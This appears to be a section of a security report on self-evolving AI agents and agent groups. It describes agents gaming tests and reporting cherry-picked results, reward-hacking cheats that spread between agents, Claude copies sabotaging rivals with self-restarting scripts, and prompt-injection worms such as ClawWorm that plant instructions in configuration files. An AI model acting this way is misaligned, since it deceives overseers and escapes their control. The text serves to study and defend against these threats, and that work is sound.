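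Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested small programs that handled simulated permissions. A fixed model edited the programs, so no version could change how later versions were made, which might happen when an agent rewrites its whole program. They also started with a correct program, a complete statement of the rules and reliable tests, and a company may have none of these. In a separate trial with customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, the cost-cutting loop did not make unauthorized actions more common. After customers withdrew consent, the model proposed such actions in 16 of 168 cases before the edits and 14 of 168 afterward. The experiments are good evidence about how an unsafe version stays in use, but they do not show how often this will happen with deployed agents.

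### Safeguards the agent can edit

In the examples so far, the tests and the rules for choosing a version have been outside the program being revised. Lin and colleagues consider agents whose safeguards are inside that program, where a permission check becomes one more thing to optimize, like search speed. They call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse" because the same system both makes the improvements and is improved by them.

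A permission check takes time and sometimes blocks a task, so a version without the check can score better on any test that does not require it. This argument fits the experiments on user consent by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in which programs became unsafe 61 times and 60 of those changes also made the program cheaper. But cost pressure is not the only cause. In a smaller comparison, all six of Qwen3 Coder's consent programs ended unsafe even when the researchers asked only for clearer code and ignored cost in choosing versions.

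An agent that rewrites itself can still have parts it cannot change. Lin and colleagues conclude that self-evolving agents have "no immutable anchor" because every component can change, including the defenses, but this is true only of some possible designs. The DGM could not alter its model, its archive or the procedure for choosing parents, and it ran in a sandbox with time limits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest going further by adding an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. A company could keep the access system, the tests and the stored versions on a machine where the office assistant has no permission to write.

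In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a guard outside the agent's program blocked every unauthorized action, whatever the program's code did. But 35 of the 288 final programs still failed to do permitted work correctly, because blocking a program's bad actions doesn't repair its code.

The agent must also be unable to change the evidence that a check uses. The DGM agent that removed the markers did not have to rewrite the checker, because the checker depended on a record that the agent could change. In the permission experiments, the environment recorded every action, so a program could not hide one by altering its output. Even with protected evidence, an agent can adapt to the tests without changing them, and pass while still failing in situations they do not cover.

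According to *Hyperagents*, the DGM's fixed procedure for generating improvements suited coding tests but limited what the system could do on other tasks. Letting the agent edit that procedure may help it learn other kinds of work, but it leaves engineers with one fewer part they can rely on to stay the same.

### Measuring drift with SAHOO

Another proposal is to measure how far a system has moved from its starting point and stop it when the distance grows too large. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, calculate a Goal Drift Index from four differences between the current answer and the first one:

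GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the initial pattern, and "structure" covers features such as length and formatting. The weights came from a small set of trial tasks. SAHOO stops the process if the index passes a reported threshold of 0.44. It also checks explicit rules and estimates the risk of losing earlier gains.

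Across 189 tasks, the average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for code, from 0.689 to 0.805 for math and from 0.678 to 0.704 for truthfulness. The system broke no rules on the code or math tasks. It broke rules 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of those violations involved making things up.

These results are weak evidence about agents that rewrite themselves. The system repeatedly prompted Qwen3-8B to improve its answers to benchmark questions, without changing the model or its program. The feedback also used known correct answers, which an agent at work would not have. Sahoo and colleagues did not test the system without the safeguards, and write only that it "would likely" drift more without them. Ordinary retrying might have produced the same gains and the same drift.

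The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that 173 of the 189 tasks converged, meaning their scores settled, but gives the share as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The correct figure is 91.5%. The paper also reports 3,780 rounds, exactly 20 per task, although the process was supposed to stop when a task converged, after about eight rounds on average.

A more basic problem is that the index measures differences in text, which can be a poor guide to differences in safety. In one case from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a program kept publishing after the user had withdrawn consent. The repair was mainly one added comparison, which checked that the saved consent was still current. A drift index would score the safe and unsafe versions as nearly identical, while a harmless rewrite in a different style could trigger an alarm. SAHOO's explicit rules are more promising because they can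 test for a particular failure.

Sahoo and colleagues call their framework "necessary but insufficient" for highly capable systems. The evidence is weaker for "necessary" than for "insufficient", because current tests and a safe fallback ended the failures in the permission experiments without any measure of drift.

### Editing a harness and inventing better training

People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses it for the full automation of AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human intervention. The DGM only improved the harness around a fixed model, though that can still be valuable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems in the original harness and 59.5% in the best harness the DGM had found. But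 they acknowledge that the underlying model limits what such a system can achieve.

To remove that limit, an agent would have to improve the model, for instance by inventing a better way to train it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

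GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training. It appeared to copy existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and reported the luckiest results, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent should not measure its own progress, just as it should not check its own permissions, because a self-improving system that accepted such reports would install changes that did nothing.

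Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also did not fully match SDPO, even though it was probably in their training data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar divide in two unpublished research projects, where the agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

AI can nevertheless speed up research that people direct. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same investigation that Anthropic has already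 crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent one technique alone. According to UK AISI, people still set the priorities in the companies' research and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

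## How attacks and bad habits spread through groups of agents

Restoring one agent to a safe version may not end a failure if other agents can pass the problem back. Suppose the accounts assistant has shared a harmful reminder skill with the sales assistant. Resetting the accounts assistant removes its copy, but the sales assistant may return the skill the next time they exchange skills.

### Channels between agents

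Agents influence one another through four main channels. They send messages, which enter the recipient's prompt as an email would. They read and write shared memory, such as a common file of customer notes. They load shared skills, which can contain code as well as text. They also pick up the behavior of successful peers, either by seeing how another agent finished a task or because an operator copies the best performer's settings to them.

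A planted instruction spreads through these channels when agents copy its text, so an investigator can often search for it. A behavior can spread without any copied text. If the sales assistant sees that threats of lawsuits bring in payments, it can write threats of its own, and a filter for known malicious messages will find nothing.

### From Morris II to ClawWorm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants, named after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. Morris II was an email containing text that made an assistant repeat that text in its own messages. The assistant stored the email, retrieved it while drafting a later reply, and so sent the text to someone new. The worm worked only while the assistant kept retrieving that email, and it never controlled the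 assistant.

ClawWorm, which its developers have since renamed *AgentWorm*, gets an OpenClaw agent to write the worm's instructions into the agent's own configuration file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent then carries out the attacker's command at each start and passes the worm on in shared chats. In all 90 trials, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts.

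The researchers tried three routes into the agent: a web page, a skill from a public registry and a direct message. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, ran the command after a restart and later sent the worm onward. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials with four models, and in 63% of 2,250 trials once a fifth model was included. It succeeded 82% of the time through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages.

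### Contacts multiplied by the chance of transmission

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects. The simplest estimate is

R = k × p

where k is the number of uninfected agents that an infected agent contacts and p is the chance of infecting each one. If p is 0.645 and each agent has one such contact, R is 0.645. A hundred infected agents infect about 65 others, those infect about 42, and the outbreak dies out. With two contacts, R is 1.29. A hundred infections then lead to 129, then 166, and after ten rounds to almost 1,300 new infections per round. The dividing line is 1/p, here about 1.55 contacts.

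An R above 1 makes growth possible but not certain. If the first agent has two contacts, it infects neither 12.6% of the time (0.355²), and about 30% of outbreaks that start from a single agent die out by chance.

The number of contacts has to include all those an agent makes while it is infected. *AgentWorm*'s projections instead assume that each agent contacts a fixed number of others per cycle and that operators clean some infected agents each cycle. With one contact per cycle and a 63% success rate, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1.63 before any cleaning. If operators then clean 5% of them, the number still grows by a factor of 1.55 (1.63 × 0.95), but if they clean half, it shrinks to about 0.82 of its previous size. A single contact per day can therefore sustain an outbreak among agents that nobody checks for weeks.

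### Why a laboratory success rate is not a transmission rate

The 64.5% figure depends on the trial limits, which allowed the worm up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. The table shows the effect of repeated attempts if each infected agent contacts two others.

| Model | Success, up to three attempts | R with two contacts | Success, first attempt only | R with two contacts |
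|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 1.68 | 62% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 1.56 | 54% | 1.08 |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 1.12 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 1.12 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 0.80 | 22% | 0.44 |

The outbreak grows on four of the five models when the worm can make repeated attempts, and on two when it gets only one attempt per contact. A real population would also mix models, including newer ones.

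The definition of success, by contrast, understates how often the worm spreads, because an agent that refuses to run the attacker's command can still pass the worm on. Across the original four models, about 76% of agents sent it onward, but only 64.5% met all three conditions for success. *AgentWorm* calls agents that spread the worm without running its command "asymptomatic carriers".

Infection was also easier in the laboratory because the agents used default settings and no other traffic competed with the worm's messages. In a busy chat, a person might notice a request to change a configuration file, and a messaging platform might shorten or block the message. *AgentWorm* therefore predicts slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory. Its projection that the worm could reach nearly all of about 40,000 OpenClaw agents is calculated from assumed contact rates.

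### The same number of contacts, very different outbreaks

The pattern of connections can matter more than the average number of contacts. In a ring of 1,000 agents, each agent exchanges messages with its two neighbors, and a worm might have a single 64.5% chance of crossing each connection. The first infected agent can infect two others, but each later one can infect only one, because its other neighbor infected it. The outbreak then reaches fewer than five agents on average.

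In the second group, 999 helpers exchange messages only with one coordinator. Each agent again has about two contacts on average, but a worm that infects one helper has a 64.5% chance of reaching the coordinator, and from there it can spread to any other helper. The expected total is about 417 infected agents. Protecting the coordinator would prevent nearly all of these infections, while protecting one random helper would barely change the total.

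In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how the connections between agents affect the spread of ideas by persuasion. They gave one agent in a six-agent coding team a belief and the aim of spreading it. The beliefs ranged from love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. When that agent could message everyone, the belief often spread. When it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, few agents adopted the belief, because it usually failed to spread from that colleague to the others.

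Messages also change as agents retell them. By the end of a longer chain of brief meetings, a claim that the agents' autonomy depended on American technology had become a remark about the type of computer they ran on. *AgentWorm*'s direct messages weakened similarly, from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion, and traveled an average of 3.0 steps out of a possible five. The version that spread through skills, which agents pass on as unchanged files, averaged 4.8 steps.

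Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They had to refine their messages through many rounds of selection, and versions that worked in one setting often failed in another.

### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

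A behavior can spread even when nobody intends it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. They covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About 80% ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and required the agent to report a task it could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if, for example, its code recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

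Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be labeled "accepted". Among single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions, not from teammates' influence.

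Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the influence of teammates, because agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others, and teams working on those problems were more likely to have a cheat in their record. Experiments in which Vaid wrote the record avoid this bias. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

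| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

One example had a large effect on all three models, and further examples added less. If each example had an independent chance of influencing GPT-5.6 Terra, as the simple infection formula assumes, three examples should have raised its cheating rate to about 89%, but the rate was 68%. Some agents seem to resist the cheat no matter how often they see it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

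When a cheat is accepted, other agents learn both that the method works and that it is allowed. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But many agents copied cheats that had no approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

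The habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This reset removed most of the effect, though a different way of taking notes might preserve more of it.

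### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

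The gap between 44% and 2% is large, but not all of the cheating came from the planted agent. Its six neighbors made up only about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so they cannot account for the 11% who cheated in the first round. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbor had. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail was one reason. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

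The task mattered even more, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also one another's neighbors. This fits the idea that in tightly knit groups, more contacts are with agents that have already seen the cheat, but Vaid warns that the experiment was too small to settle the question.

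### Selection by copying the best performer

A bad habit can become common even if no agent learns it from another. Suppose a company runs many payment assistants, and a tenth of them threaten customers with lawsuits and collect 20% more money than the others as a result. Each month the company replaces its assistants with copies of the current ones, in proportion to the money each collected. The share that makes threats rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first month (0.12 ÷ 1.02), to about half after a year and to about 90% after two years. This share grows because the company makes more copies of the assistants that threaten customers, even though no assistant changes its behavior.

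Lin and colleagues include this kind of selection in what they call collective evolution, in which agents share knowledge, compete for resources and adapt to one another. They also describe "Lamarckian" inheritance, named after the largely abandoned biological theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Agents can inherit this way because a new agent can start with an old one's skills and notes. Selection can then act on recently acquired habits, so it can work much faster than in animals.

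The principle is sound, since copying whatever scores highest also copies the methods that earned the score. How quickly this would make real groups of agents less safe is unknown. Lin and colleagues' own attack experiments tested Hermes and OpenClaw as single agents, not as competing populations. The nearest evidence is the collusion experiment by Han and colleagues, in which early successes led more agents to collude, but those agents changed their decisions and were not replaced.

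### Can individually safe agents form an unsafe group?

Vaid's results support this claim in a limited sense. With its weights unchanged, the same model rarely cheated alone but usually cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. However, many of these experiments used a single working agent and a record that Vaid had prepared. A safety test of one agent can therefore reveal the problem if it includes the kind of material the agent would see in a group.

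Conflicts between agents are harder to find this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents may add up to unwanted results in a group. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of the paper's experiments. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, a task that would have been routine for an agent working alone. Only one version could run, and none of the agents knew about the others at first. They shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts that restarted themselves after deletion, and blocked rivals' accounts.

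Some of the conflicts ended in a truce, in which the agents typically removed their harmful scripts and asked a person to decide. Each model went through 120 runs, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended this way. Before the truce, though, an agent might already have locked another agent out of a working system.

Groups of agents can also fail in less dramatic ways. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated people who shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them.

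These experiments show that a group can cause harm that its members would not cause alone. Broader claims rely more on analogy. Zhang and colleagues give groups of agents their own level in their framework. They compare that level to the social revolution in human history and argue that its risks differ in kind from those of single agents. *AgentWorm* bases its projections on models of disease. Such models help identify which quantities matter, such as contacts and cleanup rates, but they usually assume that everyone mixes at random, and few companies' agents do.

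The spread of attacks among agents also differs from the spread of disease in ways that can help or hurt defenders. An operator can reset a thousand agents at once, which doctors can't do with patients. But copies of one model are likely to share the same weakness, whereas people vary in their resistance to a disease.

### Separating agents and limiting what they share

The infection formula suggests that defenders can contain an outbreak by reducing the number of contacts or the chance of transmission. If each agent contacts five others, the chance must fall below 20% to bring R below 1. The strictest written security instructions tested in *AgentWorm* lowered the success rate from 65% to 37%. At 37%, an outbreak would die out with two contacts per agent (R = 0.74) but not with five (R = 1.85).

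Instructions worked much better in *Mind Viruses*, where a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. An important difference is that the worm looks like a routine setup procedure and, once saved, sits in the same trusted file as the security instructions, while the mind viruses are open attempts to convert the agent to a cause.

A sandbox that discarded file changes at the end of each session was more reliable. When OpenClaw ran its tools in one, the worm could not save itself and its success rate fell to zero. Blocking dangerous commands also stopped the attacker's command from running, but about 70% of agents still passed the worm on. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read in April 2026 had the sandbox switched on. An agent in such a sandbox probably also loses useful changes to its own configuration, so the sandbox suits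 self-evolving agents poorly unless another process can review and save those changes.

Authenticated messages prove who sent them, which keeps outsiders from posing as colleagues and helps investigators trace an outbreak. They do not show whether the sender is infected, so if the sales assistant has picked up a worm, its messages still carry a valid signature. Of 36 configurations that users had backed up, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not stop a worm that arrives in a chat the agent has already joined.

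Limits on sharing can restrict what agents pass on. The accounts assistant could send colleagues a customer's name, an amount and a due date in fixed fields, with no field for instructions. It could also share a new skill with one department first and with others only after a trial period. The trial period slows the spread of useful skills as much as harmful ones.

To limit the spread of bad behavior, the shared record needs protection too. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Warnings also help if they come early. When the record showed a cheat without a label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate's warning in the team chat. When the cheat was labeled accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. A similar note in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats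 from the record would stop agents from copying them.

### A team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has combined several of these measures. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. It could reach only the model, a shared code repository and a shared database, all through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor later reviewed every action.

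This design isolates the agents well from the internet but much less from one another. All 1,000 used the same database to claim tasks and share notes, so a misleading note could in principle reach the whole team. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, so it is as critical as the coordinator in the earlier example. The separate sandboxes were also meant to keep agents from overloading a shared machine. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, storage or processing power.

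The task also had an unusual safeguard, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. An agent could not get a false step accepted just because another agent had used it. The company's payment assistants have no such check on their reminders.

Cleanup after an outbreak has to cover the whole group. If operators reset agents one at a time while the others keep exchanging messages, infected agents can reinfect the clean ones. In *AgentWorm*'s projections with five contacts per cycle, 37% to 58% of agents stayed infected even when operators cleaned half of them every cycle. It is safer to stop all exchanges, clean the shared memory and skills, reset every agent, and only then reconnect them.

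## What a security analysis has to examine at each level

Operators can reset a whole group of agents only if they know which agents exist, what they share and which earlier state is safe. It is better to find this out before an outbreak. For each agent, an analyst needs to know what it can reach and change, who can influence it, and how long a mistake would last. The answers determine what to test, and the agent needs a new test whenever they change.

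### The office assistant, stage by stage

The table applies these questions to the office assistant. Each stage keeps the entries of the stages above it and adds its own.

| Stage | What it can reach | What it can change | Who can influence it | How long damage lasts | What to test | What requires a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering assistant | Text the employee pastes in | Its reply | The employee and the authors of the pasted text | Until a reset, unless someone acts on the reply | False or confidential text in replies | A new model or new standing instructions |
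| Acting agent | The mailbox and customer records | Messages, files and anything else its tools can alter | Anyone who can email the company | Hidden text goes at the reset, but sent mail can't be recalled | Whole chains of actions, with repeated injection attempts | A new tool or permission, or less human approval |
| Remembering agent | Notes from earlier sessions | Its notes | Anyone whose text it has ever saved | Until someone removes the entry and all notes derived from it | Text planted in one session and triggered several sessions later | A change in what it saves or how it retrieves notes |
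| Self-evolving agent | Its own skills, instructions or program | The same parts | Anyone who affects its feedback | Through every later version that keeps the change | The current version against the first one, over long task sequences | Any lasting change to itself, or a change in the rules it must follow |
| Agent population | Other agents and shared stores | Other agents' notes and skills | Anyone who can influence any member | Until no member or shared store holds a copy | The whole group, with one member compromised | A new member, channel or shared skill |

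The entries for reach and change have to reflect what the assistant's permissions allow, regardless of its instructions. If the assistant's account can open payroll files, those files are within reach even if the assistant has been instructed not to open them. An analyst can check this by signing in with the assistant's account and trying to open the files.

People may influence an agent without meaning harm, as customers do when they pay faster after a threatening letter. Some events in the last column happen outside the agent, such as a new company rule on who may see which invoices. In the permission experiments, programs became unsafe after such a change, although nobody had edited them since their last successful test.

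An analyst can also follow a single attack down the table. Xu and Chen chose their four layers of an agent framework to trace how an attack enters through the prompt, becomes an action through a tool, persists in stored state and spreads through connected systems. For a forged email about a new bank account, the analyst would check whether the assistant repeats the account number in a summary, puts it in a reminder, saves it in its notes, builds it into a skill and passes it to the sales assistant. Why the attack stops matters as much as where, because a harness that blocked the unknown account number will probably do so again, but if the model just happened to ignore the email, a reworded one might succeed.

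### A matrix of 25 cells

For agents that change themselves, Lin and colleagues offer a finer checklist, the Module-Lifecycle Attack Surface matrix. It crosses five parts of an agent with five steps of its update cycle. For the reminder skill, the steps are:

- Bootstrap: the company sets up the assistant with a model, tools, permissions and a goal.
- Propose: the assistant drafts the skill.
- Evaluate: the assistant or another program scores the draft, for example by how many customers paid.
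- Commit: the harness saves the skill for later use.
- Serve: the assistant uses the skill on real customers, and the results feed into the next proposal.

The table gives one of Lin and colleagues' threats for each cell, in simplified wording.

| Part | Bootstrap | Propose | Evaluate | Commit | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Backdoor in the starting model | Poisoned training data | Model learns to look safe to its judge | Compression removes safety training | Weaknesses that only the evolved version has |
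| Memory and instructions | Poisoned starting documents | False or malicious entries | Safety notes score low and disappear | Later versions inherit private data | Outsiders extract stored data by asking questions |
| Tools and skills | Excessive permissions | Unsafe or malicious tools | Tools without safety checks score better | Harmless tools combine dangerously | Hidden instructions in tool results |
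| Program | Goal that ignores safety | Edit that removes a safety filter | Version that exploits a flaw in the score | Small weakenings that add up | Permissions that grow step by step |
| Group of agents | Fake members at the start | Harmful shared knowledge | Competition that favors careless agents | Malicious agents that copy themselves | Collusion |

Some cells won't apply to a given agent. The office assistant doesn't retrain its model, so in the top row an analyst can skip the three middle steps and examine only the starting model and its weaknesses in use. Other threats can appear in two rows. Lin and colleagues separate memory from tools by form, so a reminder procedure belongs in the memory row if it is written in plain language and in the tools row if it is written in program code. An analyst who checks only the code would miss a thief's address in the plain-language version.

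### Five kinds of access

Lin and colleagues treat the five channels that an attacker might control as tiers of access. For the office assistant, the attackers would be:

1. User interface: someone who can type requests to the assistant, such as a dishonest employee.
2. External data: a supplier whose emails the assistant reads.
3. Feedback: a customer who gives high ratings or pays quickly when the assistant does something harmful.
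4. Supply chain: someone who tampers with the model or a skill before the company installs it.
5. Other agents: someone who controls the purchasing assistant or can forge its messages.

When an agent turns an attacker's email into a saved skill, an attacker with second-tier access can have a lasting effect that used to require fourth-tier access. Lin and colleagues call this "tier compression". Because of it, a company can't rank its risks by how much access an attacker starts with.

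The tiers also leave out threats that need no attacker. Lin and colleagues classify 12 of the 58 threats in their catalog this way, calling them structural. These include the gradual loss of safety training and tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together. A threat model that lists only attackers would miss them.

### Memory and instructions at the propose step

For each cell, Lin and colleagues examine which interfaces it exposes, then what can go wrong there, and finally what self-evolution adds. They call writing new memories the most critical point in this part of the agent. The exposed interfaces are the tool that saves a note, the process that condenses experience into a note, the index that later finds it, and any feedback used to improve the standing instructions.

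They list five threats. For the office assistant, these could take the following forms:

- An email leads the assistant to save a false bank account.
- An attacker describes a harmful procedure as a past success, such as "we cleared the backlog by skipping the recipient check". Agents tend to imitate successful cases without examining them closely.
- An attacker words an entry so that a search retrieves it whenever a certain phrase appears in a request.
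- Notes on how to get invoices paid gradually crowd out notes on when to stop and ask, with no attacker involved.
- Someone manipulates the scores that a program uses to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Lin and colleagues cite research in which such programs could be more vulnerable to false feedback than to malicious requests.

Self-evolution adds a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant saves the false account number and then sends 20 reminders that include it. If each reminder leaves a note in the store, there will be 20 more records that seem to confirm the forged one independently. A filter that flags entries unlike the rest will then miss the false number, and may even reject the correct one.

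To test for this loop, the analyst plants a note containing a false account number in a copy of the assistant, lets the copy work for a simulated month, deletes the note and then asks for another reminder. If the false number still appears, the company needs to find out which later notes came from the original, because deleting the original isn't enough.

Lin and colleagues argue that defenses that check a memory entry when the agent writes it will fail, because the agent's own behavior shifts to match the poisoned memory. This argument is much weaker for controls on the agent's actions. Motwani's enforced rules stopped nearly all attacks in simulation without removing the poisoned entries, so a company can defend against memory poisoning without identifying every poisoned entry.

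### The program at the commit step

When an agent rewrites its own program, each new version inherits the previous version's design. The exposed interfaces are the stored design and the mechanism that copies the design and its settings into the next version. Lin and colleagues identify two threats at this level.

A security check can weaken gradually over successive versions of a program. The assistant's first version might compare every recipient with the customer records. A later version might do so only once per customer per day, the next might skip invoices under $500, and another might skip customers who have paid before. Each edit saves time and has a plausible justification, but after ten such edits, the check may no longer stop anything that matters.

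The other threat is a delayed payload, which is code that stays inactive until a condition occurs. A program could misbehave only on the last day of a quarter, so a test on any other date would pass. Lin and colleagues infer this risk from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers trained models with hidden triggers that survived safety training. They cite no case of an agent passing such a payload to its successors, so the evidence is indirect.

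At this step, self-evolution mainly makes problems harder to detect. Lin and colleagues point out that an audit comparing version *t* with version *t* − 1 may find nothing, while a comparison with version *t* − 10 may show that no recognizable safety mechanism remains. To look for this erosion, the analyst can run the current program on cases the first version blocked, such as an invoice to a recipient who isn't in the records. To look for delayed payloads, the analyst can vary the date, the amounts and the user's identity, and read the code for conditions with no business purpose.

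### Seventeen cells without an effective defense

Lin and colleagues rate 17 of the 25 cells critical, which they define as having no effective defense. They rate seven high, where defenses exist but are insufficient, and one partly mitigated. These ratings are expert judgments based on the research literature and don't measure how often attacks succeed in each cell or how much harm they cause. An analyst can use them to decide where to look, but not as probabilities in a risk estimate.

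"No effective defense" is also hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' own experiment, in which OpenClaw's approval gate stopped all 40 attacks. They assign those attacks to 18 cells of the matrix, and only eight cells in the whole matrix are rated below critical. The gate therefore stopped attacks in at least ten cells rated critical, the rating that supposedly means no effective defense exists.

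There are two reasons not to dismiss the ratings altogether. First, the experiment checked only whether a harmful skill was saved, even for attacks assigned to the model or the program, so it is no evidence that a person could spot a harmful change in a model's weights. Second, the gate's perfect record assumes that users refuse every harmful proposal.

Part of the conflict comes from Lin and colleagues' definition of self-evolution, which excludes agents that need approval for each change, so requiring that approval can't count as a defense for a self-evolving agent. The ratings are better read as meaning that no known defense is good enough to replace human approval. That is still a serious warning, but a company can keep requiring human approval, an option that the word "critical" seems to rule out.

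### Why a test result expires

A security test produces evidence about one version of an agent, with a particular model, harness, and set of instructions, notes, skills and permissions. In Lin and colleagues' notation, a safety guarantee verified at time *t* covers only the design W*ₜ*, but by the time anyone relies on it, the agent may have changed *k* times and be running W*ₜ₊ₖ*. Their own experiment tested an approval gate that OpenClaw dropped as its default within weeks.

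To show which version of an agent a test result applies to, a company can record the result with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the agent's files and settings. If any of them changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the company knows that the result no longer describes the running agent. The fingerprint does not cover changes outside those files and settings, such as new company rules or a model that its supplier updates under the same name, so the company has to track those separately.

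Strictly applied, this would mean a full test after every saved note. The amount of testing can instead depend on what changed. A note about an invoice format might need only a few automatic checks. A new skill could require testing every task that might load it, in combination with the skills already installed. A new program or retrained model calls for the full test. However, many small changes, each too minor for a full test, can add up to a large one.

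### A decline that the alarm misses

Suppose each update lowers the assistant's refusal rate for harmful requests by 2% of its current value. The company compares each version with the one before and has set an alarm for a drop of more than 5%. After *n* updates, the share of the original refusal rate that remains is

0.98ⁿ

The refusal rate falls to 82% of its original value after 10 updates and 36% after 50. An assistant that refused 90% of harmful requests at first would then refuse about 33%. The alarm would never have sounded, because each comparison with the previous version showed a drop of only 2%. If each update had been compared with the first version instead, the alarm would have sounded after the third, when the total drop reached 5.9%. Lin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a loss of 1% per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations.

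Comparing new versions with the first one also takes fewer tests. A single update here lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 88.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would have to send roughly 4,700 harmful requests to each version. After ten updates the rate is 73.5%, and about 80 requests to each version would be enough to detect the drop from 90%. With a few hundred requests, a company that compares only neighboring versions could not distinguish the decline from chance, even with a much more sensitive alarm.

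A steady 2% loss is a simplification. In the self-training experiments by Liu and colleagues, most of the loss came early, and the customer service agent tested by Shao and colleagues changed suddenly after 50 stable rounds. An alarm that compares neighboring versions can catch such jumps and is worth keeping alongside the comparison with the first version.

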